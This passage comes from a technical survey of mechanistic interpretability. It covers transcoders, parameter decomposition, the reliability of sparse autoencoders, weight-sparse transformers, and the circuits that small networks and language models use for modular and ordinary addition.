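The main problem was false positives. On any token, 32,736 features should be inactive. Even if Llama correctly identified 99% of these as inactive, it would wrongly activate about 327, ten times the number that should be active. Its actual rate was about 80%, which would mean more than 6,500 false positives. A label can describe the passages that activate a feature very well and still apply to thousands of passages that don't activate it.

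The result depends partly on the rescaling. When Paulo and Belrose used a more accurate estimate of the features' normal activity, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero, and they expect a larger sample would help in general. Better explanations would help too. But they replaced only one layer of a small model, and avoided rewriting all the layers at once because they expected that to make the model unusable.

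So in circuit tracing, a label like "Texas" is safer as a summary of what a feature does on one prompt than as a rule for when it will be active. Ameisen and colleagues similarly mislabelled several features involved in addition until they could plot the features' activity on every possible problem.

### Splitting the weights instead

Transcoders introduce new units with new weights, so a researcher who understands a feature still doesn't know which of the model's own weights produce it, or how to edit them. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing the original weights into parts. Braun and others introduced such a method in 2025, and Bushnaq and others introduced a more scalable version the same year. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

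The method writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each component multiplies a vector, u, by how far the input points along another vector, v. The remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix, and training keeps Δ small. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Splitting a model's weights into components is only useful if the model needs few of them at a time. A second network estimates an importance g, between 0 and 1, for every component at each token. The method then multiplies each component by some number between g and 1 and runs the model with the altered weights. A component with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled to anything from zero to full strength. Training penalises high importance and any change in the model's output.

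The output should stay the same for every permitted combination of values, not just when all the unneeded components are removed together. Suppose two components push the output equally far in opposite directions. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as needed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the second version of the method sampled them at random, and the third also searches for the ones that do the most damage.

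About 10,000 components remained in use, of which the model needed 205 on an average token. The table compares the loss, the usual measure of prediction error, with the point at which the original model had the same loss during its training:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
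| Unneeded components scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed components | 2.94 | 12% |

Deliberately searching for damaging combinations did much more harm. The model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on the KL measure after 20 steps of search, and by 25 after 160 steps, when the two bore no resemblance to each other. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would be undesirable. Even so, the components are reliable only for moderate changes to the weights.

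With each method trained in its usual way, the weight-component method lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active parts. Training all the methods on the same objectives removed that advantage. A more durable difference is that giving the method up to eight times as many components did not make it use more of them, whereas larger transcoders kept dividing their features into narrower ones. A transcoder can learn a feature for one narrow context, while a superfluous weight component would do harm whenever the method switched it on in other contexts.

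Parameter decomposition also applies to attention, which circuit tracing takes as given. In the second attention layer, several heads attend to the tokens just before the current one. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one component in the query weights and one in the key weights, both spread over several heads. Removing the interaction between the two components eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, so studying the heads one at a time would have split up a single mechanism.

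In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) moved to larger models by training the components to reproduce the output of the weight matrix instead of the output of the whole model. They also tied each component to a sparse feature of the activations that determines when the component is active. They showed that a transcoder is a special case of this scheme, in which the direction that activates a feature is also the direction it reads.

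They tested one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. To test whether a component has a consistent meaning, they gave a language model four passages that activate it and one that activates a different component, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. For Gemma, the answer was right 62% of the time with their components and 20% with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing. In GPT-2, they also recovered components for known steps of indirect object identification, such as detecting the repeated name.

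In their larger-scale work, Cao and colleagues left out the training terms that require the model to tolerate different combinations of removed components, because these terms had mixed or harmful effects in their experiments. Their components are easier to interpret but have not passed the test that Bushnaq and colleagues consider necessary for showing that a component is part of the model's own mechanism.

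## Where the simpler function departs from the network

Researchers usually fit a simplified model to ordinary inputs, but they also want to know what the network will do on unusual ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified small transformers using familiar inputs, then compared each simplified version with its original on a new kind of input.

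### Matching brackets and completing code

The first task used strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer was trained on 200,000 strings, then tested on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. It was always right on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, almost always right on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

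The network seemed to use a method that people had already written by hand for transformers. The first layer computes the depth of each bracket, and the second attends to the most recent bracket at the current depth. After "( [ { }", for example, the current depth is 2, and "[" is the only bracket at that depth, so the next closing bracket must be "]".

An attention head compares a vector for the current position (the query) with one for each earlier position (the key). Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways. They used singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only the few directions along which keys and queries vary most. They replaced each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar ones. They also replaced the attention weights with one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. The first two methods used a sample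 of 1,000 training strings, while the third used no data.

With only four directions kept, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar patterns. On new patterns it often differed from the original, which still got almost all of them right. Even with eight directions, it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Simplifying the model by clustering had the same weakness, so anyone who relied on either kind of simplified model would have underestimated the network.

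One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. The one-hot version matched the original closely except on the more deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest weight but also gave the others too much. For example, if it puts a weight of 0.4 on the correct "[" and 0.3 on each of two "(" brackets, the total for "(" is 0.6, and the network may wrongly answer ")". The one-hot version answers "]", so a researcher who studied only that version would not expect this error.

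For the second task, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified them by applying SVD to one attention head at a time. Where the original model predicted the character correctly, the simplified models matched it more often for Java than for JavaScript, PHP or Go. The match was not clearly worse for Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because the surrounding text in real code also helps to predict a bracket.

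The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function than for spaces and keywords. In one model, reducing a single head to 16 directions cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. This head behaved like an induction head, so the simplification damaged a general copying mechanism, and the damage was greatest where the names were least familiar.

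### Why the gaps appear

Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that clusters and SVD directions depend on the sample, so no cluster can represent depth 12 if the sample contains no bracket at that depth. Adding unusual inputs to the sample might solve this problem. The second cause, which is harder to remove, is that SVD ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and this may have little to do with how much the network's output depends on them.

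Suppose a network encodes depth d with two coordinates. The first is 3 for odd depths and −3 for even ones, and the second is 0.1d. Over depths 1 to 10, the variance is 9 for the first coordinate and about 0.08 for the second. Keeping only the first coordinate preserves 99% of the variance but loses everything about depth except whether it is odd or even.

This is enough for "( [ { }", where "[" is the only bracket at an even depth. After "( [ { < > }", the right answer is again "]", but the most recent pair at an even depth is "< >", so the simplified model would answer ">". Friedman and colleagues similarly found that one of the main directions in their transformers encoded whether the depth was odd or even. When the predictions were wrong, the head had often attended to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow.

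The networks were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole subnetwork circuit could produce larger gaps.

### A good fit with the wrong mechanism

In the bracket task, the simplified model loses part of the network's mechanism. A sparse replacement can also add a mechanism that the network doesn't have. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, gives an example in which a transcoder replaces a single layer.

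The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each entry of its input. It can do this with two units per entry, since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these two units for each entry, so it finds the right mechanism.

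Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data. The correct mechanism needs three active features to handle p. A single feature can do the same job, for example by adding

p · ReLU(p·x − 2)

to the output. When x = p, the dot product is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature outputs p. Training penalises active features, which makes one feature cheaper than three. The transcoder did learn a feature of this kind. It also altered its ordinary features for the first three entries so that they stayed inactive on p. Its output for p can be exactly right, yet the original layer treats p like any other input.

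The two mechanisms give different outputs if we lower the third entry of p from 1 to 0.9. The layer outputs (1, 1, 0.9) in the first three places. The dot product falls to 2.9, so the special feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), assuming the ordinary features remain inactive. A graph based on the transcoder would show the first output depending on the third input, but in the layer it doesn't.

A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. For the first three entries at p, the layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the special feature's Jacobian is all 1s. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which can be estimated with little computation by nudging the input in random directions. This eliminated the special feature, but some ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

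The remedy may be harder to use in a language model. A transcoder could learn features that are steep but barely active, which would correct its Jacobian without correcting its mechanism. Superposition also adds side effects to the layer's Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out. Language models also memorise some passages, so a feature for one repeated passage may be accurate. Olah asks readers to treat the results with low confidence.

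An ordinary transcoder can also diverge only so far, because it replaces one layer and has to reproduce that layer's output. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, since their features can write directly to much later layers. According to *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, even in a toy model whose true mechanism is known. This is a reason to be cautious about the short explanations they produce, such as the one that replaced Ameisen and colleagues' seven-step "Copenhagen" chain.

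### Sparse features of random networks

If an interpretability method finds equally convincing features in an untrained network, the features are poor evidence about learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A further control kept the original weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

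Heap and colleagues scored 100 features per autoencoder. A language model explained each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether marks on certain tokens in a passage were in the right places. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

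A random network can score well because it still receives the same vector every time a given word appears. One untrained model had a feature for "trainers" and another for "papers", and features that respond to a single word are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

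Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks. Earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random networks, in both one-layer language models and chess-playing models. The result casts more doubt on the average explanation score, which many researchers had used to compare autoencoders, than on any particular feature that responds to an idea expressed in many different words.

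Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made part of the autoencoder random instead of the network. Using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they fixed either the directions that the features write or the directions that they read at random values. In a third version, the directions that the features write could change, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones:

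| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have one of 0.6 to some perpendicular direction. The activations here have 2,304 entries, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly every direction the network uses. Training could therefore move the features a good deal toward the network's directions without breaking the rule. Even so, with gaps this small, a high score on these benchmarks is only weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own features.

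### Two dictionaries from the same activations

The set of features that an autoencoder learns is often called its dictionary. If there were one correct dictionary, training should find roughly the same one whatever random numbers it starts from. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They used an algorithm to pair the features of the two resulting dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both the direction it reads and the direction it writes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

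Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. As more dictionaries were trained, the proportion of features found in only one of them fell slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Features with no counterpart in the other dictionary had lower explanation scores on average, but some were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A model may therefore represent lying even if a researcher finds no feature related to lying in one dictionary.

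Agreement depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and a softer penalty on activity instead of a fixed number of active features, found that more than 90% of features were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) likewise reports that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older type is more stable and that longer training increases agreement. But larger dictionaries agree less, and explaining large models generally requires large dictionaries.

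*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring account of the features that don't reappear. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature recurred. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred either almost always or almost never. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

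Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not simply noise. GPT-2's circle of weekdays helps explain how this can happen. Many different sets of directions can describe positions in the circle's plane, so two autoencoders could represent the plane perfectly without sharing any of those directions. If this explanation is right, a researcher can trust that the region exists but shouldn't draw strong conclusions from any single direction within it.

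Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Researchers able to train several dictionaries could therefore avoid much of the instability.

### The cost of what is left out

The share of variance that an autoencoder reconstructs is weak evidence of whether its features are correct. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 entries each from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK recovered 99.9% when every direction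 was equally common, but concepts in real text vary enormously in frequency.

A more direct way to express the error is to put the reconstruction into the network and measure how much worse the network predicts text. The usual score is

share of loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L) / (L_zero − L),

where L is the normal loss, L_rec is the loss with the reconstruction and L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. Since zeroing the activations can ruin a model, the denominator is often large, which makes the score look good.

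Bushnaq and colleagues split a four-layer model into weight components. One simplified version of the model had a loss of 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original. If zeroing had raised the loss to 5.31, the simplified version would have recovered 1 − 0.13/2.60 = 95% of that increase. But the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training compute, so "95% recovered" and "as good as a model with 27% of the training compute" could describe the same error. The second description is more informative, because much of what a language model learns late in training improves its average loss only slightly.

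Defenders of sparse features have two replies. The first is that training can target the right error. The end-to-end dictionaries in the 2024 work that found stable seeds learn to preserve the network's output, so they don't need features for details of the activation that later layers ignore. The second is that what the features must achieve depends largely on their purpose. Olah argues that features are a valid way to describe what the activations contain, as long as each has a clear meaning and together they explain the activations. Someone who only wants to know whether a model represents a certain concept therefore needs less from them than someone who wants a graph of how the model reached an answer. But a large reconstruction error is still a problem by Olah's standard, because features that leave out much of an activation don't explain it.

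### Training the network to be simple

These problems arise because the researcher studies a replacement for the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the replacement by training networks that are easier to read from the start. Transformer Programs do this too, but they restrict the network much more. The OpenAI networks are close to ordinary GPT-2-style transformers, except that nearly all their weights are zero.

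The training data was Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It began with nearly all the weights in use and reduced the number gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. In most places in the network, the program also set three-quarters of the activations to zero.

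The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest subnetwork that could do it. Every neuron, every channel of an attention head and every place where a layer reads or writes an entry of the residual stream had its own switch. Switching off a component fixed its value at its average over the training data. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to minimise the errors on the task plus a penalty for the number of components left on.

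These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits that performed the task equally well in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Holding everything outside the circuit constant preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely reduced performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The model closes with a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark otherwise.

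Gao and colleagues could predict errors from a circuit for closing lists. The model has to write one closing bracket for a flat list and two for a list inside another list. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. Two opening brackets among eight tokens, for example, would give an average of 0.25, but two among 40 would give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.125 for a flat list with one opening bracket among eight tokens.

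The mechanism should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, even in the complete model. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a flat list also made the model close two lists, as the mechanism implies. Long lists caused the same kind of error in ordinary models of similar ability. These tests are more convincing than a close fit on familiar code because the explanation predicted mistakes on a new kind of input, which Friedman and colleagues' simplified models had failed to do.

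Gaps remain between the circuits and the full model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Some of the nodes had additional meanings on other code. The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that uses random replacements instead of averages, so they may leave out something the model uses.

### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

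Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. For a given total number of weights, a sparser model is worse at predicting code, although a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such networks ever to match the most capable models.

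They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. Before each layer, one "bridge" translates the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the opposite direction. They also train hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the ordinary model's predictions. A researcher can then change an interpretable activation in the sparse model and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary one.

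In one test, the input contained a double quotation mark, and the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single". When translated to the ordinary model, this change made it much more likely to close with a single mark. In a second test, they tried to make the ordinary model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", which ends in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

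A bridged model is also an approximation, so it can differ from the ordinary model in the ways already described. It has an advantage over a transcoder with fixed attention because the sparse model computes its own attention and training tests it in combination with the ordinary model at many depths. But the evidence so far comes from two small tasks in one four-layer model. Gao and colleagues suggest that a bridged model for a narrow but important subject, such as deception, might be feasible even for a large network.

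Researchers have since begun to examine weights one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested the coding model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia 70M. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. Together with the zeros, which need no explanation, these interpretable weights make up a large share of all the weights. But one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so a list of interpreted weights does not yet explain how the model performs a task.

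### Checking an approximating function

Researchers should choose test inputs based on what the simplification discards. If it keeps only the main directions of variation, the test should include inputs on which small differences matter, such as deeply nested brackets. The tests should also cover several kinds of unfamiliar input, since one-hot attention passed every test except the one on depth. Researchers should compare errors too, because an approximation's correct answer counts against it when the network gets the same input wrong.

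They should then make the same change in both systems and compare the effects. For a transcoder, they could change the layer's input slightly in many random directions, which would have exposed Olah's special feature. Gao and colleagues warn against relying only on swaps between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. A swap between them therefore doesn't test the part of the circuit that copies the name.

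The best random baseline repeats the whole procedure on a network whose random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that such networks resembled trained ones more closely than networks at the start of training did, so using the initial weights would make the method look better than it is. As with control tasks for probes, the useful figure is the difference between the trained network's score and the random network's score.

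Finally, researchers should report how much the approximation leaves unexplained, both on ordinary text and on the unfamiliar inputs. A remainder that is tiny on average could still contain the 1% of variance that distinguishes depth 2 from depth 4. Researchers can test this by running the approximation on the same input with and without the remainder. If it produces the network's answer only with the remainder, the features alone don't explain that answer.

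## Addition studied by both strategies

Researchers have applied both strategies to addition, sometimes in the same language model. They have described what they found as rotation, table lookup, and a collection of rules of thumb. Some of these descriptions may refer to the same mechanism.

### Adding by rotation

On a clock face, 10 o'clock plus five hours is 3 o'clock. Modular addition works the same way on a clock of any size. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

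The network places each number a at the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

which amount to rotating by one angle and then by the other. Finally, the output weights compute a score for each possible answer c:

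cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores.

For 100 + 30, the total is 130, so the right answer is 17. With c = 17, a + b − c is 113, every angle is a whole number of turns, and all five terms equal 1. If the circles have equal weight, the scores for 17 and two wrong answers are as follows:

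| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle alone, 25 scores 0.998 and is almost indistinguishable from 17. The other circles separate them.

### How they found and tested it

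Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by inspecting the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present, and later parts of the network used five of them. The attention weights and the neurons were also periodic.

Together with the trigonometric identities, this pattern suggested an algorithm that could be tested. If the network used it, the output weights should read from ten directions in the feed-forward layer, a cosine and a sine for each circle, and the activations along them should be multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance along each direction. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

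Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the feed-forward activations, the network did worse than guessing. These results are good evidence that the network depends on the waves and little else.

So the work used both strategies. Inspection and curve fitting suggested the algorithm, and the algorithm then predicted the effects of the interventions. The fitted formula had a lower loss than the network itself (4.7 × 10⁻⁸ against 2.4 × 10⁻⁷), so it does not describe the network exactly. But both losses are tiny, and what the formula omits seems to be mostly noise.

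The algorithm also helped to explain how the network learned. Networks trained on this task first memorise the training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly, a pattern called grokking. This network made that jump after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it did using only the five frequencies, and found that its performance on this measure had begun to improve long before the jump. The network built the rotation algorithm gradually, and its answers to new pairs improved sharply once a penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers.

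*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network doing modular addition with pictures also has periodic features, which combine through the same identities. This method of addition is therefore not limited to transformers that read symbols.

### A second algorithm with the same circles

Networks whose embeddings form a circle can use that circle in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 positions. They called the rotation method the Clock algorithm and found that some networks use a different method, which they called Pizza.

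The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies on the line through the centre that joins 3 and 9. So do the midpoints of 2 and 4 and of 7 and 11. All three pairs add up to 6 on a 12-hour clock, so each line corresponds to one answer, and the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply.

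The weakness of Pizza is that two opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line. The score for answer c on one circle is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

and the first factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Clock has only the second factor. So the algorithms make different predictions about the right answer's score, which should depend on the difference between the two numbers under Pizza but not under Clock.

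Zhong and colleagues tested this on two one-layer transformers, one with normal attention and one with constant attention weights. In the network with constant attention, the right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tested only Clock could therefore have mistaken the wrong algorithm for a rough approximation of the right one. The network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

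The researchers then varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks that kept more tended to learn Clock, and those that kept less tended to learn Pizza. The transition was sharp, and wider networks needed more attention to learn Clock. Some networks seemed to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers, had circular embeddings by a strict test. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later work, so the list of known algorithms is far from complete even for this small task.

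### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each element. The reorderings of five objects form another group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks handle all such tasks using a generalised form of rotation. The network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations, so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

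Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied similar networks and concluded that they use cosets. One such coset contains every reshuffling that moves the first object to third place. If one reshuffling moves the first object to second place, and the next moves whatever is in second place to third, together they move the first object to third place. Enough facts of this kind determine the whole answer, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

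Much of the evidence for one of these readings is also evidence for the other. One standard way to write a reshuffling as a matrix puts a 1 in row 3, column 1 if the reshuffling moves the first object to third place, and a 0 there otherwise. Each entry therefore shows whether the reshuffling belongs to a particular coset, so a neuron that tracks that coset also tracks the entry.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained, and combines them into a fuller one. It tests the new account by turning it into a proof that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The proof has to be shorter than a check of every input, so it must rely on the proposed structure, and it fails if that structure is missing. The account passed this test for a large fraction of the networks,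 and many of those that failed lacked the proposed structure. The new account reconciles the two earlier ones where they concern the same networks, but the results also confirm that networks trained on the same task can differ.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a similar common description of modular addition, which networks solve in quite different ways. For addition modulo n, earlier work had found about n/2 frequencies in one-layer feed-forward networks but far fewer in one-layer transformers. An abstract algorithm can cover both, but it gives less detail about what any one network does.

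Sometimes a network's method seems less interpretable than it is because researchers have looked at the weights in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn modular multiplication convert it to addition, and that they use only a few frequencies when analyzed with a Fourier transform designed for multiplication. The transform designed for addition had made these networks appear to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method.

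Multiplying 2 by 4 on a clock with seven positions illustrates this conversion. The powers of 3 on this clock are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, we add 2 and 4 to get 6, and the sixth power is 1. This is correct because 2 times 4 is 8, which is one more than 7. Othello-GPT's representation of the board had likewise looked nonlinear until researchers described the discs as "mine" and "yours".

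### Language models and the number helix

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, without being required to represent numbers on a circle. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two integers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for different numbers had strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and along their main direction of variation the activations changed roughly linearly with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore postulated that the model represents a number a using nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They called this a generalised helix. For 36, the period-2 pair shows that the number is even, the period-10 pair shows that it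 ends in 6, and the linear value and the period-100 pair give its approximate size.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the activation for the first number with a reconstruction of a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer that fitted the new number. They compared the helix with the real activation and with other simple codes:

| What replaces the activation | a + b | a × 1.5 |
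|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Nine main directions of variation | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovered most of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not, so the formula would not fit just any data. For multiplying by 1.5, whole-number division and solving simple equations, the original helix did worse than nine directions chosen only because the activations vary most along them. This suggests that the model's representation of numbers contains more than the helix.

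Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. When the researchers kept about 1% of the neurons and replaced all the others with their average values, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. When they also replaced the inputs to the neurons they had kept with fitted waves, about three-quarters of the performance remained.

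Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. They have good evidence that the inputs and the output are represented as helices, but they could not isolate the step that combines the input helices, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not either. The Pizza algorithm also starts with circular codes and produces a circular code for the sum, so the experiments support rotation more as a description of the result than of the method.

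### Approximate size and last digit

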